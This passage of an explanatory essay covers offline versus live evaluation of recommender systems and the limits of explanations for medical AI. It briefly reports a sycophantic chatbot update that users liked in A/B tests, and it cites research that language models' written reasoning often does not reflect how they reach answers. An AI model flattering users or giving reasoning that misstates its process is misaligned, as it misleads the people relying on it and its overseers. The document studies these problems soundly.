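where r̂(x, π) is the predicted reward of whatever the new policy would do. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, proved that the result is accurate if either the reward model or the model of the old policy is good. The table shows this for "always show B", whose true click rate we take to be 8%.

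| Predicted click rate for B | Assumed chance that the site showed B | Weighting alone | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% (wrong) | 10% (right) | 8% | 7% + 1% = 8% |
| 8% (right) | 20% (wrong) | 4% | 8% + 0% = 8% |
| 7% (wrong) | 20% (wrong) | 4% | 7% + 0.5% = 7.5% |

In the first row, the model predicts 70 clicks from the 1,000 views of B, but there were 80. Each of the 10 extra clicks has a weight of 10, so together they add 100 clicks per 10,000 views, or 1 percentage point.

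The method can also reduce noise, but only if the reward is predictable. Even a perfect estimate of B's click rate lowers the standard error only from 0.89 to 0.86 points, because nobody can predict which 8% of users will click. Gilotte and colleagues left the method out of their comparison partly because clicks are hard to predict when only about one advert in a thousand gets one. If the reward were reading time, with an average of 8 minutes and a standard deviation of 1 minute, the standard error would fall from 0.24 minutes to 0.03.

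Doubly robust estimation still needs overlap. If the site never showed B, the records can't be used to correct the model's predictions for B, and the estimate relies on those predictions alone.

### Offline scores against live results

Companies can check these methods against live experiments, or A/B tests. In an early comparison at a Swiss news site, *Offline and online evaluation of news recommender systems at swissinfo.ch*, Garcin, Faltings and colleagues (2014) found that recommending the most popular stories was the best strategy by simple offline scores and the worst one live. A likely reason is that popular stories account for many of the recorded clicks, though many readers would have found those stories without a recommendation.

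Weighted estimates have done better. In *Offline Evaluation to Make Decisions About Playlist Recommendation Algorithms* (Gruson, Chandar and colleagues, 2019), researchers at Spotify tested 12 playlist recommendation policies on live users and scored the same policies from old records. The reward was whether someone who saw a playlist streamed a track from it for at least 30 seconds. The 12 policies form 66 pairs, so a random ranking would order about 33 of them correctly.

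| Offline method | Pairs in the same order as the live test | Offline rank of the live winner |
|---|---|---|
| Weights capped at 100 | 44 | 7th |
| Weights capped at 1,000,000 | 47 | 4th |
| Weights capped at 100,000, divided by their total | 54 | 2nd |
| A small set of fully random recommendations | 46 | 6th |

The third method is useful for choosing which policies to test, since its top two were also the top two in the live test, though in reverse order. But the researchers found the best cap by comparing the estimates with the live results, and a team without such results could easily have chosen a worse one. With the cap of 100, the estimates had small standard errors and most differences looked statistically significant, yet the policy ranked first was one of the four worst in the live test.

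Gilotte and colleagues compared offline estimates with 39 past A/B tests at Criteo. The correlation between estimated and actual improvements was −0.15 with plain capping and 0.49 with their best method. Plain capping missed 64% of the real improvements, and the best method missed 16%. They consider such misses worse than false alarms, because a false alarm leads to one unnecessary A/B test, while a missed improvement never gets tested.

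Recent studies suggest that even the simpler scores can predict live results, though not reliably. In *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, Wilm and Normann (2025) trained one model at the German online shop OTTO with an adjustable balance between predicting clicks and predicting orders. They tested five settings on live users for two weeks, with 26.5 million recommendations in all. Their offline score was recall, the share of clicked items that the model had ranked in its top 20. A 1% rise in recall went with 0.9% more clicks per recommendation but 0.2% fewer purchases per click, and sales still rose overall. This is good evidence for using recall to tune that model, but five settings of one model can't show whether recall would rank different models correctly.

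*On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* (Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand, 2026) ranked about a hundred model configurations on each of two datasets, first using ordinary records and then using much fuller information about what people liked. For films, the two rankings agreed weakly under most versions of the ordinary test, and the best version put roughly 70% of pairs in the same order. For short videos, where 1,411 people had watched nearly all of 3,327 clips, every version tended to reverse the ranking, and the worst put only about 20% of pairs in the same order. Neither dataset involved a live test, and the researchers did not establish why the results differed. One possible cause is that some models treated the share of a video that someone watched as a rating.

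Offline and live results can also differ for reasons that have little to do with the records. *PAIR* (2026) describes a new way for LinkedIn to find people to recommend. The new method did much better offline than the old one, but the live gain was smaller, partly because a second model re-ranks the candidates before users see them. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026) reports that scoring the same sessions offline and live uncovered many bugs in the live system. In Microsoft's *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), one of the larger improvements came with no change to the model. Programmers dismissed 22% fewer suggestions once the editor stopped repeating those they had already ignored, a drop that no offline test of the model alone could have predicted.

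### What random assignment fixes

A live experiment, like a drug trial, randomly selects who gets the new policy, so those who get it and those who don't otherwise differ only by chance. Comparing the two groups requires no model of the outcomes and no assumption about hidden confounding, and it works for actions that nobody has tried.

Luck still matters when effects are small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the click rate from 5% to 5.05%, a site needs about 3 million page views in each group.

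A randomized test can also measure the wrong outcome. OpenAI's A/B tests of its sycophantic update correctly showed that people seemed to like it.

### Slow changes in users

Companies usually care about results over months or years, but most tests are much shorter. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, summarise a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. They say tests typically last between 3 days and 3 months.

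The experts largely agreed that short tests usually get the direction of an effect right. In 95% of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months. But two months is not very long, and Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce. Companies also tend to stop tests with very large effects early, so the tests that run longer are not a representative sample.

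The exceptions are often changes to the quality of what people see:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time up after three months |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell at first | Time spent up after a year |
| Facebook removed some quality checks from its ranking for a random group | Activity up after a month | Activity down after two years |

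A team that judged these changes by their early results would have made the wrong choice each time, even with perfect randomisation. Clickbait gets clicks immediately, but users take longer to lose interest in a site full of it.

Effects can also grow or shrink without changing direction. At the music service Pandora, the effect of changing the number of adverts could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months. At Pinterest, adding notification badges raised the number of daily users by 7% at first and by 2.5% in the long run.

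Averages over active users can hide losses, as *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* (2026) points out. Suppose 1,000 users average 10 clicks each, and a new design drives away 200 light users who made 4 clicks each. The remaining 800 still make 9,200 clicks, so clicks per active user rise from 10 to 11.5 while total clicks fall by 8%.

Some companies try to predict long-term effects from early measurements, called surrogates. If they learn the relationship from ordinary user data, confounding can mislead them, since people with more free time both click more now and stay longer. In a 21-month experiment at Pandora, such methods sometimes got even the direction of the effect wrong. A surrogate can also stop predicting long-term effects once teams try to improve it directly. One expert at the workshop gave the example of a team that tries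 to increase day-seven activity by sending everyone a notification every seven days. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment, and that even a few such experiments are valuable for checking surrogates.

### Effects of one user on another

The usual analysis of an A/B test assumes that one person's treatment doesn't affect anyone else's outcome. This is often false when people compete for the same things. Suppose a town has 100 hotel rooms and 200 people who want one. A booking site gives half of the people a faster page, and they book 60 rooms while the others book 40. The test shows a 50% advantage for the faster page. But if the site gives it to everyone, people will still book 100 rooms, so the effect on total bookings is zero.

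*When Does Interference Matter?* (2024) notes that researchers have studied this bias extensively but have paid less attention to how often it leads companies to the wrong decision. A site could reduce the bias by showing the new page to whole towns chosen at random. *Two-Sided Prioritized Ranking* (2025) explains that this makes the test less sensitive, because there are fewer towns than customers, and that many markets have no clear boundaries between groups.

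### When a live test is unsafe or too expensive

*On (Normalised) Discounted Cumulative Gain as an Off-Policy Evaluation Metric* (2023) lists three drawbacks of live tests. Engineers must bring the new policy up to production standard, the company must wait days or weeks for a result, and a bad policy may harm users. Gruson and colleagues give the example of a team that can test 200 ideas a week offline but only five live. Offline evaluation is therefore a useful filter even when it makes many mistakes, provided that a live test follows.

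Some live tests are objectionable in themselves. The grocery service Instacart ran tests in which it charged shoppers different prices for the same item in the same shop. After public criticism, it announced in December 2025 that it would end them.

The case for using old records is stronger in medicine, because testing a bad policy on patients can kill them. No hospital could randomly send asthmatics with pneumonia home to see how many die. But hospital records are also much less suitable than website logs, because a website's software can record the exact probability of each choice. Hospital records often leave out factors that affected both treatment and outcome, and they often include too few similar patients who received the treatment the new policy would choose. The method is therefore most reliable in settings like websites, where a live test would be easy to run anyway.

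The relative seriousness of different errors also depends on how the estimate is used. When an estimate wrongly favors a new policy, a website runs an unnecessary A/B test, but a hospital that relies on the estimate instead of running a trial gives patients harmful treatment.

A hospital can improve its future records by randomising only where doctors think either choice is reasonable. For example, it could use a coin toss to decide whether patients with mild pneumonia stay in hospital or go home with a follow-up call. The hospital would then know the probability of each choice and could use the records to evaluate many different rules for those patients. It would still have no evidence about sending home the patients whom doctors were unwilling to include.

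## What explanations can add to accuracy

A trial can show that using a model helps patients even if nobody understands how the model works. Many doctors, lawyers and researchers also want an explanation, and often say this is because test scores are weak evidence. An explanation can help close a gap between training and use only if it contains the information missing from training or leads someone to look for it.

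### Readable models and explanations added later

Some models are short enough to read. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives an example that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three past offences, and for anyone with more than three past offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On records from Broward County, Florida, this model had about the same error rates as COMPAS, a commercial product with more than 130 inputs that American courts use in bail and parole decisions.

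A program found these rules by searching for the list that minimises

share of training cases the list gets wrong + λ × number of rules.

If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if doing so reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point, which keeps the list short.

A post-hoc explanation, such as a SHAP score, does not change the model. For medical images, the usual kind is a heat map. The simplest version calculates, for each pixel, how much the model's score s for a diagnosis would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. This is the gradient, the list of derivatives ∂s/∂x₁, …, ∂s/∂xₙ, where xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i. The software highlights the pixels with the largest values.

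A gradient describes the model only near the case in question. Suppose a model computes s = a × b from two inputs. For a patient with a = 1 and b = 4, the derivatives are 4 for a and 1 for b, so a looks four times as important as b. The order reverses for a patient with a = 4 and b = 1. Lipton warns that moving a single pixel can produce a very different heat map. Another common method, which fits a small linear model to the large model's predictions around one case, has the same limitation.

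Rudin objects that a post-hoc explanation can never be completely faithful to the model. If it matched the model in every case, people could use it and discard the model. This argument applies best to explanations that are simplified copies of a model. A gradient is exact for what it measures, but it leaves out most of the model.

An explanation can also match a model's outputs while misdescribing how the model produces them. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores and concluded that the scores depended on race, even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all. Age and criminal history are correlated with race, and if COMPAS uses them in a non-linear way, a linear model could wrongly attribute some of their effect to race.

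### Facts that no account of a model contains

Even if a hospital had a perfect account of its model, with every calculation clear to any doctor, the account would describe only the model. If two different situations produce the same training records, they lead to the same model and the same account, even if the right decision differs. The pneumonia records, for example, would have been identical whether asthmatics had a 2% or a 20% risk of dying at home.

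| Gap | What a perfect account could reveal | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-in label | Which facts raise a patient's predicted spending | How ill the patients with low spending are |
| Confounding | How much the predicted risk falls as HDL rises | Whether raising HDL prevents heart attacks |
| Past treatment | That asthma lowers the predicted risk of death | How asthmatics would do without intensive care |
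| Low benefit | Why a student's predicted dropout risk is high | Whether tutoring would help that student |
| Distribution shift | That a skin cancer model relies on ink marks | Whether doctors at the next hospital draw such marks |
| Feedback | How new crime records would change the predictions | How patrols change what the police record |

Everything in the last column is a fact about people or institutions, so somebody has to measure it. Explaining the model can still help people decide what to measure. The asthma rule alarmed researchers because they already knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. To prevent a mistake, an explanation has to show the faulty pattern, and the reader has to recognise the fault and know what to do instead. If each of these three steps succeeded half the time, an explanation would prevent one mistake in eight.

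Explanations should help most with shortcuts, because they can show that a model relies on an ink mark, and any doctor can see that ink doesn't cause cancer. They are less necessary for stand-in labels, since Obermeyer and colleagues discovered the bias in the health-cost algorithm without knowing how it worked internally. A clear explanation may even mislead when there is confounding, because a graph in which risk falls steadily as HDL rises looks like a reason to prescribe a drug that raises HDL.

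### The case for glass-box models

Rudin wants glass-box models for high-stakes decisions and argues that they are rarely much less accurate than black-box models. If the data consist of meaningful facts such as age and past offences, simple and complex methods usually perform about equally well. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, the methods differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models helped the team find errors in the data and correct false assumptions, which improved the predictions significantly. The later work on pneumonia also fits the argument, since the readable model was as accurate as the others.

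Short models also reduce clerical errors. If staff enter 1% of COMPAS's inputs wrongly, the chance of at least one error on a form with 130 inputs is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or 73%. If they had to enter only age, sex and past offences, the chance would be 3%. A judge can also see what a short list of rules leaves out. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current offence, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

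These are good reasons to choose the readable model when two models are equally accurate, but they don't show that it is fit for its purpose. The three rules predict arrests, which depend partly on where the police patrol, and you can't tell how much from reading the rules. Rudin's claim about accuracy is also harder to defend for images and text than for tables. Rudin reports some success in building readable parts into image models, but nobody has a readable model that can do what today's chat assistants do.

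Lipton doubts that simple types of model are always easier to understand. A linear model with thousands of inputs or a very deep decision tree may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. A linear model may also need heavily processed inputs to match a neural network's accuracy, and its weights then apply to quantities with no everyday meaning. Lipton found this in earlier work with medical records. Rudin's list of three rules avoids the problem only because the program that found it penalised every extra rule.

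### Treatments that doctors cannot explain

In *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, Blackman and Veerapen (2025) review 34 publications on whether medical AI must be explainable and find no consensus and no trend over time. They name the ethicist London as the leading opponent of requiring explainability. London argues that doctors often can't explain why a treatment works, and that the results of careful tests are frequently more reliable than the theories offered to explain them. If so, choosing a less accurate model because it is easier to understand would harm some patients, some of them fatally.

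Many cases from medical history support London's view. Doctors have prescribed lithium for mood disorders for decades without being sure how it works. Surgeons used to perform radical mastectomies because a plausible theory held that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed that smaller operations worked as well. There was also a plausible explanation for why the drugs that raised HDL should work.

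However, the comparison with lithium depends on what the tests measured. Trials of lithium measured whether patients got better, but most predictive models have passed only tests of accuracy, and even an AUC of 0.90 doesn't show that using a model helps patients. A model that reduced deaths in a good trial has the same kind of support as lithium, even if nobody can explain it.

Critics quoted by Blackman and Veerapen also argue that the results of drug trials carry over to new places better than the results of AI tests do. One model for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during development, but at a hospital in Thailand it could not grade many of the pictures because the lighting was poor. Another critic argues that a doctor prescribing lithium can at least check whether the patient resembles the people in the trials. Blackman and Veerapen reply that doctors can do the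 same with an unexplained model by comparing the patient with its training data. This is a good reply if the developer publishes who was in the data.

*The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends explainability on the different grounds that clinicians may prefer a system they can interpret to a more accurate one they can't, and that even the best model does no good if doctors ignore it. But in interviews for *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, most clinicians had no particular wish to understand how software reads heart traces if its accuracy was high. One who was already overwhelmed with information wanted "to know less".

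Another argument for explanations comes from *“Just” accuracy?*, which holds that fair procedures for allocating medical care require them. On this view, a patient who loses a place to someone else is owed a reason, even if giving reasons improves no decisions. Trials couldn't refute this, because it isn't a claim about results. The argument also counts against explanations that sound right but are false. Lipton compares such explanations with those given in college admissions, where praise for an applicant's "leadership" has sometimes disguised racial discrimination.

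### Searching for an unknown shortcut

Rudin describes a neural network that picked up on the word "portable" in X-ray images, which described the equipment, not the patient's body. Rudin writes that a readable model, or even a post-hoc explanation, would have revealed the problem.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations expose such shortcuts. They planted a false clue in the training pictures of one class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. In a set of hand X-rays, for example, they put a tag on every picture of a child who had not reached puberty. They counted a model as flawed if adding the clue to pictures of other classes switched more than 85% of its predictions to the class that carried the clue in training. The figure was below 10% for the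 sound models in the comparison.

Heat maps highlighted the tag in flawed models, but often in sound ones too. The researchers scored each map by its similarity to an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, with 1 for a perfect match. In a test with dog breeds, simple gradient maps averaged 0.71 for the flawed model and 0.76 for the sound one. All the heat-map methods did poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

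They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog breed model for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some participants received a warning about possible false clues. The table gives the median answers.

| What participants saw | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning |
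|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Heat maps | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| The training pictures that most influenced a prediction | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for how much the model relies on named concepts | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and the concept scores clearly rejected the flawed model. Concept scores work only if someone names the right concept, such as stripes, so they are more useful for checking a suspected shortcut than for finding an unknown one. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is effective when the user doesn't already know about the shortcut.

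That conclusion is slightly too harsh. Without a warning, all three kinds of explanation lowered the median rating of the flawed model from 4 to 3, though this was not enough for people to reject it. Heat maps did so without lowering the rating of the sound model. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to measure how well explanations detect unknown shortcuts, and argues that some explanations may be effective. A good score on such a measure shows that an explanation carries information about the shortcut, but not whether people notice it.

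### Clinicians with a biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 American hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged how likely it was that each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They averaged 73.0% accuracy on two patients they diagnosed without help. They then diagnosed six more after seeing predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. A random half of the clinicians also saw heat maps. The table gives the change in accuracy from the unaided level, in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

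| Model | Predictions only | Predictions and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, heat maps improved accuracy by 2.3 points, which could easily be due to chance (interval −2.7 to 7.2). Even an improvement of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians less accurate than they were without any model.

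In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith report that one biased model predicted a high chance of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over, and that the heat maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. Although these faults were not subtle and the explanations showed them, clinicians mostly failed to recognise them or to discount the predictions.

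*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), which argues for verifying models instead of explaining them, cites the 9.1-point fall in a passage on how explanations can be counterproductive. But accuracy fell by 11.3 points without explanations, so this experiment is evidence that heat maps failed to protect clinicians from a bad model, not that they increased the harm.

Later reviews mostly agree that a model's correctness matters more than its explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight of the studies it covered (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% working alone, 87.7% with a model's predictions and 88.5% with heat maps added, but the increase from adding heat maps was not statistically significant. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted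 Decision-Making in Medicine* found that the correctness of the advice and clinicians' existing attitudes to AI had more consistent effects than explanations did.

Some results are more encouraging. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes a study in which explanations helped clinicians accept correct recommendations and reject incorrect ones. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, people reading radiology reports sometimes corrected a wrong answer after seeing the explanation for a wrong prediction. Earlier trials summarised in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) suggest that an explanation's format matters and that less experienced clinicians gain the most.

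Studies that test only correct advice can't show whether explanations help people spot bad advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found that explanations raised accuracy, but the advice in that study was always correct, so anything that made people trust it more would have raised accuracy.

### Explanations written by language models

Language models explain their answers in ordinary sentences, which should be easier to check than a heat map. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. In the study, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone. The other three saw output from GPT-4, now an old model, in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or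 no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

Radiologists who saw the model's reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone (interval 5.3 to 19.2), and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only its diagnosis (0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

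Their data give limited support for that explanation. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its answers. It got 16 of the 20 cases right in this format and 15 with the plain diagnosis, so some of the radiologists' advantage may have come from better advice. When the researchers kept only the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, the radiologists' accuracy was 94.0% with reasoning and 89.6% with the plain diagnosis, and the reasoning no longer had a significant effect. They note that this also removed the cases where the model's help made the most difference. A separate analysis that adjusted for whether the advice was correct still favoured the reasoning.

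The most direct evidence is how often radiologists followed bad advice. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, they accepted the diagnosis 30.4% of the time with the reasoning and 30.6% with the plain format. With the list of five, they accepted the wrong first choice 80.0% of the time. These figures are rough because the wrong cases were few and differed between formats, but they show no sign that reading the reasoning helped radiologists catch errors.

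*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment in which people judged claims with an AI system's advice. Participants rated having an explanation as more helpful than having none. They reported using explanations 55.5% of the time when the system was right and 48.1% when it was wrong, so they distinguished only slightly between right and wrong advice. They said they could sometimes spot errors by comparing the explanation with the evidence, which suggests that an explanation is more useful when the reader has something to check it against.

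*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should stop presenting a model's written reasoning to users as an explanation. It cites studies in which the written steps did not reflect how the model reached its answer, and notes that users often see only a summary written by a smaller model. It also cites evidence that people may trust a system more when it appears to give an explanation, even if the content is random. The paper reports no new experiment. A radiologist can still check whether the reasoning is medically sound, but can't assume that it led to the diagnosis, even if it is sound.

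### Explanations for developers

Developers have more time than a doctor on a ward, and they can act on an explanation by changing the model. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should judge an explanation by the decisions it makes possible. The paper cites work on robots in which researchers estimated how each training demonstration affected performance and removed the harmful ones. The robots then achieved the best results to date with 33% of the original data.

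Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that such successes are a small part of the field. They also cite a benchmark for steering language models in which ordinary methods, such as changing the prompt or training the model further, often did better than methods based on the model's inner workings. For a developer, the relevant comparison is between working on explanations and the best other use of the same time, which may be another round of testing.

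### Trials, monitoring and better targets

The most direct way to find out whether a model helps patients is a cluster-randomised trial, in which a random selection of caregivers gets the model. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call this the best experiment for showing that a deployment is safe. Researchers randomise caregivers instead of patients because a doctor who sees predictions for some patients may start to treat the others differently.

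These trials have to be large. Suppose a model lowers deaths from 10% to 8%. If researchers could randomise patients individually, they would need about 3,200 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But patients on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes, so each one adds less information. The required number grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of patients per ward and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With 100 patients per ward and a correlation of 0.02, the factor is about 3, so the trial needs around 19,000 patients on 190 wards. It also evaluates one version of the model in one setting. If the result is disappointing, the trial won't reveal what to change, and an explanation might.

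Where a trial isn't feasible, van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest smaller clinical studies. They also say that, besides accuracy, hospitals may need to monitor treatment decisions and patients' outcomes, including outcomes in important subgroups chosen in advance. In the radiotherapy example, this would have shown that survival among patients with fast-growing tumours had halved while the AUC rose. Smaller harms are harder to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in survival from 40% to 35%, a hospital would need about 1,500 such patients before it began using the model and 1,500 after. Even then, something other than the model might have caused the fall.

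Van Amsterdam and colleagues also recommend a third option, prediction under intervention. Such a model addresses the gaps caused by past treatment and by low benefit, whereas explaining an ordinary risk model can only reveal them. It can also be a glass-box model.

Other researchers try to limit the damage from wrong predictions by withholding them. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians deciding how to treat acute respiratory failure. Seeing inaccurate predictions made their decisions worse, and withholding them undid part of the harm. But when the software gave no prediction, clinicians more often failed to treat patients who needed treatment. The researchers also knew which predictions were wrong, whereas a hospital's software would have to estimate this.

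### What regulators ask for

Malcom and Smith report that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has asked developers of medical AI to make a model's logic transparent or explainable so that clinicians can review it. Jabbour and colleagues tested a common way of doing this in an experiment and found that it did not protect clinicians from a biased model.

The FDA also expects monitoring after deployment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues examined its principles for good machine-learning practice (2021) and for planned model updates (2023), which developers can describe in advance to avoid needing a new approval for each one. Both documents mention monitoring for safety but focus mostly on predictive performance. The European Medicines Agency's reflection paper on AI in the lifecycle of medicines, as it stood in 2024, likewise recommended planned monitoring only of performance, which can look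 good even when a model harms patients.

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". That wording may not cover a model that only advises a doctor. Lawyers and ethicists disagree about whether the regulation creates a right to an explanation or merely recommends one. Rudin adds that it is unclear whether such an explanation would have to be accurate or complete.

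Rudin proposes two stricter rules. The stronger one would ban unreadable models from certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable model performs equally well. The weaker one would require anyone introducing an unreadable model to report how accurate readable alternatives are. Either rule would give companies a reason to try readable models first. But both rules depend on how well models perform, and if regulators measured performance on ordinary hospital records, a readable model that rated asthmatics as low-risk would pass.
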